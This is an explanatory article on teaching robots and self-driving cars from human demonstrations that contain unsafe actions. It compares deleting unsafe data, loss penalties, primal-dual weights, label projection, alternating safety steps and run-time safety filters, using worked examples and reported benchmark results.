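# Learning from human demonstrations that contain unsafe actions

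## What does a learner copy from people, and why not just delete the unsafe parts?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of someone else doing it. It is useful because, for many tasks, such as gripping an object, a person can show the right behaviour far more easily than an engineer can write a formula that rewards it. Researchers have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot arms and video games. Training a language model to predict the next word of human text is technically imitation learning too.

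The records, however, include people's unsafe behaviour. Drivers speed, roll through stop signs and follow too closely, and machine operators take shortcuts. A program that copies them well copies this too. Researchers are working on several ways to keep the skill and leave out the unsafe behaviour. They may build a known rule into the training, penalise each unsafe step, infer the rule from what people avoid doing, or rank the records from worse to better. A much simpler idea is to delete the bad parts of the data and copy the rest.

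### What behaviour cloning copies

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a task made up of successive decisions. At each step the learner is in a state s (such as a car's position, speed and sensor readings of its surroundings), takes an action a (steering, throttle, brake) and moves to a new state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions that a person or an expert controller took in them. Any such sequence, whatever produced it, is called a trajectory, and its number of steps is the horizon. A policy, written π, is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, and today it is usually a neural network. It can be deterministic, always giving the same action in the same state, or stochastic, giving each action a probability and drawing one at random.

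Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to get a policy out of demonstrations, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call it the dominant approach where the learner has only recorded data. The engineer cuts the demonstrations into N pairs of state and action and trains the network to predict the action from the state, much as one trains a network to predict a label from a photograph. What the network ends up doing depends on how the engineer scores a wrong prediction:

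- The count of disagreements, (1/N) Σ 1[π(sᵢ) ≠ aᵢ], treats every wrong action as equally wrong.
- The logarithmic loss, Σ log(1/π(aᵢ | sᵢ)), grows as the policy gives less probability to the action that the demonstrator took.
- The squared error, (1/2N) Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖², suits actions that are quantities, such as a speed or a steering angle. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, start from this loss, with demonstrations that need not be safe.

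None of these formulas has a term for safety, so they give a step recorded on an empty road the same weight as one recorded two metres from a cyclist.

Suppose 100 drivers come to the same stop sign in the same conditions, and 70 roll through at 5 km/h while 30 stop. A policy trained with the logarithmic loss does best by giving rolling a probability of 0.7. If it samples its actions, it rolls 70% of the time, so its violation rate (the share of test runs in which it breaks the rule) equals that of the drivers. A policy trained to minimize the count of disagreements does best by rolling every time, because rolling differs from 30 drivers and stopping differs from 70. It therefore breaks the rule more often than the drivers it learned from. The same thing happens if an engineer trains with the logarithmic loss and then has the policy always take its most likely action.

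Squared error gives the oddest result, a speed that nobody drove. The speed v that minimises 70(v − 5)² + 30v² is the mean, 3.5 km/h. Its average squared error is 5.25, against 7.5 for always rolling at 5 km/h and 17.5 for always stopping, so it is the best imitation by this measure, even though a learner that drives at this speed never stops.

If the proportions are reversed, with 70 drivers stopping and 30 rolling, the likeliest-action policy always stops, so it obeys the law more often than the drivers it learned from. The sampling policy rolls 30% of the time, and the squared-error policy creeps through at 1.5 km/h on every run. Whether cloning removes a bad habit or spreads it therefore depends on what most drivers did and on the choice of loss, and engineers don't normally choose either with safety in mind.

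### Reward, cost and two kinds of limit

To a traffic court, 3.5 km/h and a full stop are different things. To give a learner that difference one needs a separate number for it. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which goes back to work by Eitan Altman in the 1990s. Each step carries a reward r, for how well the task is going, and a cost c, for how unsafe the step is. In the form that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory τ, C(τ) is its total cost, and the aim is to find the policy π that solves

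maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ.

E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and κ is the limit. Because this expected-cost constraint limits only the average, individual runs can exceed κ. For example, if a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and κ is 0.1, a policy that crashes once in ten runs meets the limit exactly.

An every-step constraint rules this out by requiring h(s) ≤ 0 at every step of every run, where h is a function that is positive in any state that breaks the rule. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adopts this form because an average constraint is taken over start states and trajectories together, so even the best solution under it can include individual trajectories that violate the rule. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also points out that, with a limit on each step, low cost at one step cannot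 offset an excess at another.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how limiting damage in every run differs from limiting average damage. The learner repeatedly chooses between left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and right, which ends the run. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run has damage 5. If only the average may not exceed c, an optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. With c = 5, that probability is 5/6. Average damage and average reward are both still 5, but one run in six has no damage and about a third of runs have more than 5.

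A limit on average cost can sometimes also limit the share of runs that are unsafe. If cost is never negative and the limit κ is zero, practically every run must cost nothing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a limit set at the lowest possible cost a hard constraint and any looser limit a soft one. With a small positive limit, if the average number of unsafe steps per run is at most δ, then at most a share δ of runs can contain an unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its cost function on this relation. Over the T + 1 states of a run, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, so an average total of zero or less guarantees that at most a share δ of runs contain an unsafe state. The converse does not hold, because a few unsafe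 runs can raise the average a lot. If a car leaves the road in one run out of a hundred and then stays off it for fifty steps, only 1% of runs contain a violation, but the average is 0.5 unsafe steps per run. Once the limit exceeds one unsafe step per run, it no longer restricts the share of unsafe runs, since every run may contain a violation.

### States that have failed and states that are bound to

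A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fallen tree on a road too narrow to swerve. Its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the braking rate, so it needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. The failure set contains the states in which the rule has already been broken, which here means the car is touching the tree. If the car is 20 metres from the tree and still travelling at 20 m/s, it is outside the failure set but will hit the tree whatever the driver does. Such states make up the unavoidable-failure set, which control theorists call a backward reachable tube.

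*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) defines the unavoidable-failure set as the states from which no way of acting can keep the system out of the failure set for all time against the worst disturbance the model allows, such as wind or friction. All other states are safe. The unavoidable-failure set includes the failure set itself. The tree's position is the same for every driver, but the larger set depends on the vehicle and the road. On a wet surface that halves the braking rate, the same car's point of no return moves from 25 metres before the tree to 50.

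For anyone labelling recordings, this means that the mistake comes before anything visibly goes wrong. A label on the collision marks a step at which no action would have helped. The action to unlearn came a few seconds earlier, when the driver kept a foot on the throttle at 26 metres.

### How small copying errors grow

Each stop-sign policy copied the demonstrations perfectly, as measured by its own loss. A real network makes errors, and in a sequence of decisions, an error changes the next input. For example, a cloned driver that drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb is now in a position that the human drivers were seldom in. Its training data has fewer examples from that position, so it is more likely to make another error.

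Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, let J be the expected total cost of a run, and let T be the horizon. In the version that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give, the cloned policy π and the expert π* satisfy

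J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can occur, and the other from the steps that remain, since a policy in unfamiliar states may incur the full cost at each of them. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, the extra cost can reach 1 over a run of 100 steps and 100 over a run of 1,000 steps. The bound is tight because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

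The right-hand side includes the expert's own cost, J(π*). If cost counts broken rules, the bound guarantees only that a perfect copy (ε = 0) will break no more rules than the demonstrators did. More data and larger networks reduce ε but don't change J(π*).

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy for compounding errors. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs the partly trained policy, has the expert label the states it reached with the right actions, adds those labels to the data and trains again. If the policy then errs at rate ε in the states it visits, the extra cost over T steps falls to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows roughly linearly with T. DAgger requires an expert who can label new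 states during training, which an archive of recorded driving does not provide.

For more than a decade the square looked like the penalty for working from recordings alone. Foster and colleagues showed that much of it came from the choice of loss and the way of analysing it. They train with the logarithmic loss and compare whole trajectories, asking how likely it is that learner and expert differ anywhere in a run. For a deterministic expert this probability is the same whether one runs the expert and checks the learner against it or the other way round, so the step from the expert's states to the learner's, where the old analysis lost a factor of T, costs nothing. If the class of policies Π under consideration contains the expert, the shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

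8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and R the largest total reward a run can earn. When every step can earn up to 1, R equals the horizon and the growth is linear, provided that the policy shares its parameters across steps, as nearly all networks in practice do. In their experiments on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider, the normalised shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

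A crowd of drivers, though, acts like a single stochastic expert rather than a deterministic one, rolling through the stop sign with probability 0.7. Foster and colleagues prove that for stochastic experts, the number of demonstrations needed does grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case, with or without interactive help. Fewer are needed if the expert's variations make little difference to the total reward. In a real crowd, a driver who rolls through one sign will probably roll through the next, and a policy that takes only the current state as input cannot reproduce that consistency.

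Steering and braking raise a different problem because they are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) observe that the linear result relies on a measure of error that counts a steering angle as wrong even if it is off by a thousandth of a degree. No learner can reduce this error when a deterministic expert chooses from a continuum. They construct systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the experts are smooth and deterministic, and prove that any smooth, deterministic imitator can still accumulate error exponentially in the horizon. The data fit two possible systems, and any way of matching the expert destabilises one of them. This result applies to every algorithm that learns from the recordings alone, including offline reinforcement learning. If the system itself is unstable, no choice of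 policy prevents exponential error.

These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues saw no growth on Walker2d, even though it also has continuous actions. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, policies that commit to several actions at a time did better than single-step ones, and so did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. They also prove that plain cloning suffices if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over its states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the same two remedies, longer chunks of action and more varied data. The second matters here because deleting the unsafe parts makes the data less varied.

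### Deleting the unsafe parts

Deleting the unsafe examples works at the stop sign. If we remove the 70 drivers who rolled through and clone the 30 who stopped, all three losses produce a policy that stops. This works because somebody could tell the two groups apart, plenty of good examples remained in exactly the same state, and the discarded records held nothing else of value. Longer recordings rarely meet these conditions.

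Removing whole demonstrations that contain unsafe actions also discards the competent driving in them. If a driver has a 1% chance of breaking some rule at each step, independently of the other steps, only 37% of 100-step trips and 5% of 300-step trips are clean. The clean trips are also unrepresentative, because a trip is more likely to be clean if nothing difficult happened on it. Swerving cyclists, blocked lanes and ambulances coming up behind tend to disappear from the data, along with the trips in which somebody handled them imperfectly. This reduces coverage, which is how well the data include the states and actions that the new policy will meet. A policy cloned only from trips in easy traffic has no examples of getting out of difficult traffic, which it will sooner or later drift into as its errors compound.

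Removing single steps keeps far more data but leaves gaps in it. If everyone who comes up behind a parked lorry crosses the solid line to get past, deleting those steps leaves no example for that state. The network will still produce an action there, extrapolated from states it treats as similar, and quite possibly the same manoeuvre the engineer removed. Deleting a step removes an example of the action but does not train the network to avoid it. And if the engineer deletes only the steps where the violation is visible, pressing the throttle at 26 metres stays in the data as an example to follow.

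The most direct large-scale test of deletion is in DSRL, a benchmark by Liu, Guo and colleagues. It has 38 simulated tasks in robot control, navigation and driving, with more than 75,000 recorded trajectories. Later work, such as *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also uses it. For each task, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained policies to imitate either all the data or only the trajectories whose total cost was within the limit. They scaled reward by the range seen in the task and divided cost by the limit, so a scaled cost above 1 exceeds the limit. Each figure is an average over three limits, three training seeds and 20 test runs.

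| Group of tasks | Tasks | Reward, all data | Reward, safe only | Cost, all data | Cost, safe only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (robots) | 21 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 3.03 | 0.75 |
| BulletSafetyGym (robots) | 8 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 3.36 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 9 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 2.06 | 0.58 |

Deleting the unsafe trajectories and cloning only the safe ones cut the safety cost to between a quarter and a third of what it was when cloning everything. It also raised the number of tasks kept within the cost limit from 7 to 31 out of 38. Reward fell by about a fifth to a quarter on the robot tasks and by more than half in driving.

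Results on individual tasks vary widely around the averages. In the running tasks with a speed limit, deletion can lower cost without lowering reward. The simulated Walker2d robot kept its reward of 0.79 while its cost fell from 3.88 to 0.04, presumably because running a little slower takes much the same skill. In PointCircle1, a navigation task, cost fell from 3.98 to 0.16, but reward also fell, from 0.79 to 0.41. In CarCircle2, the safe-only policy's cost was still more than three times the limit. In the driving task labelled "hardsparse", deletion lowered reward from 0.42 to 0.17 and raised cost from 1.80 to 3.25. The appendix describes safe-only cloning as below the limit on all tasks, but the table in that appendix shows seven tasks where it is not.

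Three features of the test limit what one can conclude about people. First, the demonstrators were software agents that Liu and colleagues had trained with safe reinforcement learning under a range of cost limits, so the data contained competent trajectories at many levels of caution. Human archives may contain few trajectories that are both skilled and free of unsafe actions. Second, the limits were generous, between 10 and 80 units of cost per run. A trajectory counted as safe if its total stayed below the limit, so the "safe" data could still contain unsafe steps. Finally, the benchmark measured average cost, and an average of 0.75 could include some very bad runs.

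A learner can still act unsafely even if every action it copies is safe. Cao and Borrelli cloned a simulated racing expert whose every action had gone through a safety filter, which replaces a proposed action with the nearest one it can certify as safe. The clone still broke the limits in 24 of 360 test runs.

### What a method knows and what it can promise

Deletion uses a single judgement per record, keep or discard. The alternatives differ in what somebody has to supply.

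The most informative input is a stated rule, meaning a formula or test that can be applied to any state and action, including those nobody recorded. Cost labels put a number on each recorded step, and the learner has to estimate the cost of everything else. A ranking shows that a person judged one demonstration better than another, but not which step made the difference. Demonstrations alone are the least informative, and are useful only with an assumption about the people in them, usually that they respected the rule and otherwise pursued a known goal. The assumption of a known goal is needed because, according to the survey of inverse constrained reinforcement learning, many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour equally well.

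Guarantees differ at least as much, and paper titles use the word "safe" for all of them. The weakest guarantee is that the policy's action obeys the rule in the states it was trained on. Cao and Borrelli analyse their method at this level and recommend keeping a run-time filter as a fallback, because a moving car soon meets situations that are not in the recorded data. An expected-cost constraint gives a guarantee only on average, so individual runs can still exceed the limit.

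The probability stated in a safety guarantee may be the chance that a run stays safe or the chance that training succeeded. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies the second. With probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, its average cost stays within a limit, though single runs may still exceed it.

The strongest guarantee is that the safety constraints hold at every step. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review of the field, ranks this highest of three levels of safety, above probabilistic constraints and soft ones that allow some slack. The guarantee holds only if the run begins outside the unavoidable-failure set, the action is safe in every state the system visits, and the model of the system is correct. For example, a filter designed for dry tarmac, where the car can stop within 25 metres, would let it continue at 20 m/s until it was 25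 metres from the tree. On the wet road the car needs 50 metres to stop, so it would start braking 25 metres too late.

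## How can a known safety rule be built into behaviour cloning?

Suppose an engineer knows the rule exactly and can compute, for each state s, the set C(s) of safe actions, which are those that keep the system out of the unavoidable-failure set at the next step. For example, when the car is 26 metres from the fallen tree, travelling at 20 m/s and choosing a new action every tenth of a second, its safe actions are to brake at between about 4 and 8 m/s². If it brakes more gently, it passes the point of no return before it can act again. Some of the recorded drivers kept a foot on the throttle here, and the engineer wants a policy that copies the drivers except where they acted unsafely.

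An engineer can build in a safety rule in five common ways: add a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss, add a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically, correct the demonstrations before cloning them, alternate imitation steps with safety steps, or train the clone as usual and correct its actions while it runs. Only the last needs an extra component after training.

### A penalty in the loss

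The usual penalty is the squared distance from the policy's action to the nearest safe one, multiplied by a weight λ. Say the demonstrated action is 3 and the largest safe action is 2, in metres per second past a loading bay. Above the limit, the loss for an action a is

½(a − 3)² + (λ/2)(a − 2)².

Its slope, (a − 3) + λ(a − 2), is zero at

a = (3 + 2λ)/(1 + λ),

which is 2.5 for λ = 1, 2.09 for λ = 10 and 2.01 for λ = 100. No finite weight brings it down to 2. At exactly 2 the squared penalty is flat, so it exerts no pull, while the demonstration still pulls upwards with a slope of 1. Cao and Borrelli prove the general statement. If the imitation loss still has a slope at the best safe actions, training with a finite weight cannot come to rest there. Where it does come to rest, the distance from the safe set equals the slope of the imitation loss divided by λ.

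One remedy is to train against a stricter limit. With a limit of 1.9 and λ = 10, the optimum for this demonstration is exactly 2, but a demonstration at 4 would still give 2.09, so the margin must be large enough for the worst demonstration in the data. Another remedy is to penalise the excess itself instead of its square. The slope of that penalty doesn't shrink as the action comes down to the limit, so here any weight of at least 1 holds the action at 2. The weight needed depends on how far the demonstrations exceed the limit, which varies from state to state.

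Large weights have a drawback too, because a steeper penalty requires smaller learning steps to avoid overshooting. For this loss, the analysis gives a step size below 2/(1 + λ). Cao and Borrelli measured the effect of the weight on a problem with a known best answer, in which a network plans how to push a point mass to position 14 without passing 15. Without a safety term, 58% of runs left the permitted range. With a penalty, 49% did at λ = 10, 10% at 100 and 1% at 1,000, even though the network was trained against a limit of 14, which gave it a margin. By λ = 1,000 learning had slowed, and the plans ended further from the best answer than at 100.

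A penalty therefore guarantees nothing at any particular weight λ, but once training has converged, violations on the training states tend to shrink as λ grows.

### A weight that adjusts itself

Primal-dual methods spare the engineer the choice of λ. They treat it as a price that rises while the policy breaks the rule and falls while the policy has room to spare. In the loading-bay example the loss becomes ½(a − 3)² + λ(a − 2), and for a given λ the best action is 3 − λ. After each round the program updates the price:

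λ ← max(0, λ + α(a − 2)).

Starting from λ = 0 with α = 0.5, the action goes 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on towards 2 while λ approaches 1, so the bias disappears. With α = 2, however, the action alternates between 3 and 1 forever.

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) reports a proof that, under mild assumptions, such updates can reach the constrained optimum in constrained Markov decision processes. However, *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) reports that the method is sensitive to the starting value of λ and that λ can oscillate, which makes learning unstable. A single λ controls only one number, normally the average cost, so even a perfect run of the algorithm limits expected cost without ensuring safety at every step.

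Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, tried three versions on 12 simulated robot tasks. Their learner practises in the simulator. A second network learns to distinguish the learner's steps from the expert's, and the learner earns reward for steps that the network classifies as the expert's. The cost of each step is known but the limit is not, so they set the limit at the expert's average cost. One version uses the plain update for the penalty weight on cost, and another tunes that weight on held-out data. The third has no penalty weight and instead switches between only reducing cost, when the learner's average cost is above the expert's, and only imitating. Imitation without any cost term exceeded the expert's cost on all 12 tasks. The plain update still exceeded it on seven tasks, the tuned one on six and the switching rule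 on five. A learner that stayed within the limit could still be as unsafe as its demonstrators, who averaged 51 unsafe steps per run on one navigation task.

If no policy can satisfy every rule, some violation always remains, and the Lagrange multiplier that penalises it keeps growing. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, study this in a toy driving problem where a pedestrian may step onto a crossing. One rule caps total acceleration at 2.5. The other requires braking of at least v²/(2d), where v is the speed and d the free distance to the pedestrian. If the pedestrian appears late, the car cannot obey both. Andrews et al. argue against deleting recordings of such cases, because they show how an expert acts in an emergency.

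Their method combines a self-adjusting price with a squared penalty for each rule, and lets the penalty on the acceleration rule fade relative to the one on the pedestrian rule. They prove that training then satisfies the pedestrian rule exactly, breaks the acceleration rule as little as possible, and imitates within what is left. The proof needs a convex problem, which a neural network's training is not, and a pedestrian rule that some policy can satisfy. In 2,000 simulated runs per policy the results were as follows:

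| Policy | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Clone, pedestrian rule given priority | 0% |
| Clone, both rules weighted equally | 14% |
| Clone, acceleration rule only | 31% |

In the last row, enforcing a sensible comfort rule alone made the learner much more dangerous than the drivers it copied, because it could no longer brake hard enough.

### Correcting the demonstrations first

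If the engineer can compute C(s), a more direct method is to replace each demonstrated action with the nearest safe one, a step called projection, and clone the result. In the loading-bay example, the 3 becomes a 2, and the network learns 2. Unlike deletion, projection keeps an example for every recorded state. With squared error, the corrected demonstrations are the best possible safe imitation of the originals, so a network that reproduced all of them would solve the constrained problem on the training data.

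Correcting the labels guarantees that the labels are safe, but not that the trained network's outputs will be. Real networks miss their targets slightly, and the loss penalises errors equally in either direction. For a corrected label of 2, outputs of 1.9 and 2.1 have the same error, but only one of them is safe. Correction makes this worse in one respect, because it moves every unsafe label to the edge of the safe set. This helps explain why Cao and Borrelli's clone of a filtered racing expert still broke the track limits. The fast line in racing runs close to those limits, and Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) observed in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* that a small deviation in a tight, fast bend can be enough to break them. The clone's own actions also lead it into states for which nobody corrected any label.

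### Alternating imitation and safety steps

Cao and Borrelli's own method keeps correcting during training, and it corrects the network's actions instead of the expert's. Each round t has two parts:

1. The program takes one ordinary gradient step on the imitation loss.
2. It then takes a block of K safety steps. For each one it computes the network's current actions on the training states, finds the nearest safe action to each, and adjusts the network towards those.

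K grows slowly, as the logarithm of t. In the loading-bay example, suppose the action is at 2 and the imitation step moves it a tenth of the way to 3, to 2.1. If each safety step halves the excess over 2, the action moves to 2.05, 2.025 and 2.0125, and a long enough block brings it as close to 2 as needed. The demonstrations exert no pull during these safety steps, whereas a penalty applies both pulls at once, so the action settles where they balance.

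A variant of the method uses less computation by finding the nearest safe actions once per round and holding them fixed as targets. It can get stuck, because a network with shared weights may be unable to produce all those actions at once, however many steps it takes. Recomputing the targets as the network changes removes this problem, because the network then only needs some way of moving its actions towards the safe set.

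The main theorem covers the refreshed version, for a fixed set of training states, convex sets of safe actions (any mixture of two safe actions is also safe) and exact computation of the nearest safe action. It makes two assumptions about how a change in the network's weights moves its actions:

- An imitation step moves them towards the demonstrations, with an error of at most a fraction κ of the intended move, apart from a remainder that dies out.
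- A safety step moves them towards the nearest safe actions, with an error of at most a fraction κ_S of the move, where κ_S is below 1.

If the blocks keep getting longer and the actions never stray without limit, the distance between the network's actions and the safe set then shrinks to zero on the training states. If κ + κ_S is also below 1, the actions end up no further from the best safe imitation than

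d · (κ + κ_S)/(1 − κ − κ_S),

where d is the distance from the demonstrations to the safe set. With both errors at 0.1 this is a quarter of d, and if the demonstrations were safe to begin with it is zero. The theorem says nothing about states outside the training data.

The method behaved as the analysis predicts on the point-mass problem. After 1,200 to 3,800 gradient steps, compared with 4,000 for each penalty weight, between 0 and 1% of runs left the permitted range. About 70% of the training states needed a correction. Cao and Borrelli then changed the task so that only 1.5% needed one, and the method stalled. Each safety block made more than 93% of its change on states that needed no correction.

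### The racing test

Racing resembles the second case. A simulated car drives round an L-shaped track, the expert is a planning program that maximises progress, and training uses DAgger. A filter finds safe actions by testing 57 candidates around the proposed one. It keeps a candidate if a backup controller, which brakes and steers to the centreline, would then keep the car on a slightly narrowed track for 15 predicted steps. Each trained policy then drives without a filter from 120 starting points, for up to 800 steps or 12 laps. A run counts as a violation if the car strays more than 0.55 metres from the centreline or turns more than 90 degrees from the track's direction. Lap times include only laps completed before the first violation.

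| Policy | Runs with a violation | Share | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with run-time filter | none | 0% | 5.219 |
| Plain cloning | 55 of 360 | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 21 of 360 | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 149 of 720 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Primal-dual, final λ about 19 | 46 of 360 | 12.8% | 5.178 |
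| Alternating, fixed targets | 44 of 720 | 6.1% | 5.142 |
| Alternating, refreshed targets | 7 of 720 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The alternating method was about six times safer than the best penalty at nearly the same speed. A heavier penalty made the results worse, contrary to the formula for a single action. A policy trained with the smaller steps that the theory requires at λ = 10 broke the limits in 271 of 360 runs. The primal-dual weight behaved much like a fixed one.

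The seven violations came from two of six training runs, five from one and two from the other, so the policy's safety depends partly on luck in training. The alternating method also has a weight, which scales its safety steps. At weights of 10 and 100 it had 13 violations in 1,080 runs, but at weights of 1 and below it had 137, hardly better than plain cloning. The logarithmic schedule mattered less than the theorem suggests, since a constant block of seven safety steps gave 9 violations in 360 runs. The alternating method takes extra computation, but the penalty method still had 41 violations in 720 runs when given the same number of safety updates.

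The theorem does not explain these numbers, because its conditions do not hold. The filter changed the action in only 6 to 7.5% of the states used for safety steps. A network shares its weights across all states, so a correction for one bend also alters the steering on the straights. Between 88 and 95% of the squared change in each safety block occurred in states that needed no correction. κ_S is therefore about 0.94 or more, and κ + κ_S is no longer below 1. The filter's set of safe actions is also not convex, and the training data change as the policy drives.

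Cao and Borrelli trace the gain to those data. They froze the final collection of states and labels from an alternating run and trained a fresh network on it by plain cloning. The new network had 13 violations in 360 runs, close to the 9 of the alternating policies that had gathered the data. A network trained the same way on the final data from a plain-cloning run had 110. The safety steps apparently shape the policy early on, while it is still collecting data, so that it visits states where the expert's labels teach safer behaviour. The evidence is incomplete because retraining adds noise of its own (the 110 is twice the 55 violations of the original plain clones) and nobody repeated the test with data from the penalty method.

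If the explanation is right, the benefit depends on DAgger, so an engineer who has only an archive of recordings cannot count on it.

### When nobody can compute the safe set

The racing filter needs a model of the car and its exact position and speed. The earlier study by Cao and colleagues dropped both requirements. Their learner sees the road through a front camera and measures its own velocities, while the training program treats the car's dynamics as unknown. It trains one network to predict the next state and another to estimate the probability p that a state is safe, in the sense that some way of driving could still complete the task from there. The loss adds a penalty to the squared imitation error:

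‖π(y) − a‖² − λ log p(next state),

where y is what the camera and sensors report and a is the expert's action. A next state that is certainly safe adds nothing, one with even odds adds 0.69λ, and one with a 1% chance of being safe adds 4.6λ.

The labels for p come from the driving runs. Every state in a successful run must have been safe. A failed run can also contain safe states, because a car that crashed at the third bend was probably fine at the first. The program therefore drops any state from a failed run that is surrounded by known safe states within a radius ρ, and labels the rest unsafe. A large ρ can leave unsafe states unlabelled where the safe region has an inward corner, while a small ρ leaves safe states wrongly labelled unsafe.

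With camera input, the policy completed 50 laps in a row within about 80 rounds of training, while plain cloning with DAgger never completed more than ten. The policy averaged 5.67 seconds per lap against the expert's 4.81, about 18% slower, and stayed away from the walls. When the learner had access to the full state, its lap times were similar on average to those of plain cloning and more consistent.

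These results are harder to interpret than those of 2026. All test runs began from the same starting point, and training stopped once the policy had completed 50 laps for the second time, so the stopping point depended on the test results. The method is also a weighted penalty, with the weaknesses of one. Its measure of safety is only as accurate as the two learned networks it relies on, and it has no formal guarantee. Its advantage is that it can work from a camera, unlike a filter that needs the exact state.

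### A filter that stays on

A run-time filter checks every action before it reaches the motors, so it controls what the network does even in states that the data lacked, which none of the training designs can do. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the many variants within one framework. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) built a filter for a miniature racing car and tested it on a real track in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*.

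At every step their filter receives a proposed action a and searches for a plan of N future actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{N−1} that solves

minimise ‖a − a₀‖²,

subject to two conditions: every predicted state stays on the track, and the last one lies in a terminal set, a group of states near the centreline from which a simple controller can keep the car on the track indefinitely. The filter applies a₀ and discards the rest. If the proposed action can begin such a plan, a₀ equals a and nothing changes (apart from a small term that Tearle and colleagues add for smoothness). Otherwise the car gets the closest action that can.

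The guarantee follows by induction. If a valid plan exists now, then one step later the rest of that plan, followed by one action of the simple controller, is also a valid plan. A safe action is always available, so the car never leaves the track. Like any every-step guarantee, this one holds only if the model is correct and the car starts outside the unavoidable-failure set. It also requires a terminal set in which the simple controller can keep the car on the track, so that a safe action exists beyond the end of the plan.

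In practice, engineers loosen these conditions. Tearle and colleagues turned the track edge and the terminal set into soft constraints so that the solver always returns an answer. This reintroduces a penalty where the guarantee was supposed to be exact. Their terminal set is also strictly valid only on stretches of constant curvature, not where one stretch meets the next. The car still stayed on the track while a human driver deliberately steered it towards the wall. With the filter on, the team could train a network by DAgger on the physical car, and after a few rounds the filter rarely had to make large corrections.

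Other filters use a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from breaking the safety rule, and limit how fast that margin can shrink. Engineers usually write the function by hand, though it is sometimes learned from demonstrations. Both kinds certify actions, unlike a learned monitor that only raises an alarm.

How much a safety filter reduces task success depends on how it corrects the policy's actions. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, cloned human demonstrations on a robot arm that sorts blocks beside a person, takes blocks from a hand and feeds someone with a fork. Without a filter, the policies were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run contained a violation. The team's filter only slows or stops the arm along its path, so the arm stays in positions that resemble the training data. It removed all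 violations and left task success at 80%, against 79% without it. With a filter based on a control barrier function, which pushes the arm sideways, the policy succeeded in only 43% of the sorting runs, against 80% with braking. The sideways pushes moved the arm into positions that the policy had not learned to recover from.

The braking filter's guarantee assumes known limits on measurement error, on how far the arm strays from its path, and on how fast people move. It also depends on the definition of safety. In the sorting task, a robot that has fully stopped counts as safe even if the person then touches it. Braking also cannot steer the arm around an obstacle that stays in its way.

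Moroncelli and Roveda (2026), in *Certify, Then Select*, avoid most corrections by choosing among several action sequences. A diffusion policy produces a different sequence each time it runs, so they draw eight, discard those that fail the safety check and execute the one that a learned score ranks highest. In a simulated task of moving a can, under five rules absent from the demonstrations, the unfiltered policy broke the rule in up to 73.5% of runs. An ordinary filter cut this to at most 2.5%, and the robot finished the task within the rules in 37 to 61% of runs. Selection raised this completion rate to between 70 and 89%, with violations in at most 0.5% of runs. Most of the improvement came from the learned score. Checking before ranking mattered mainly where an ordinary filter would have had to change the action a lot.

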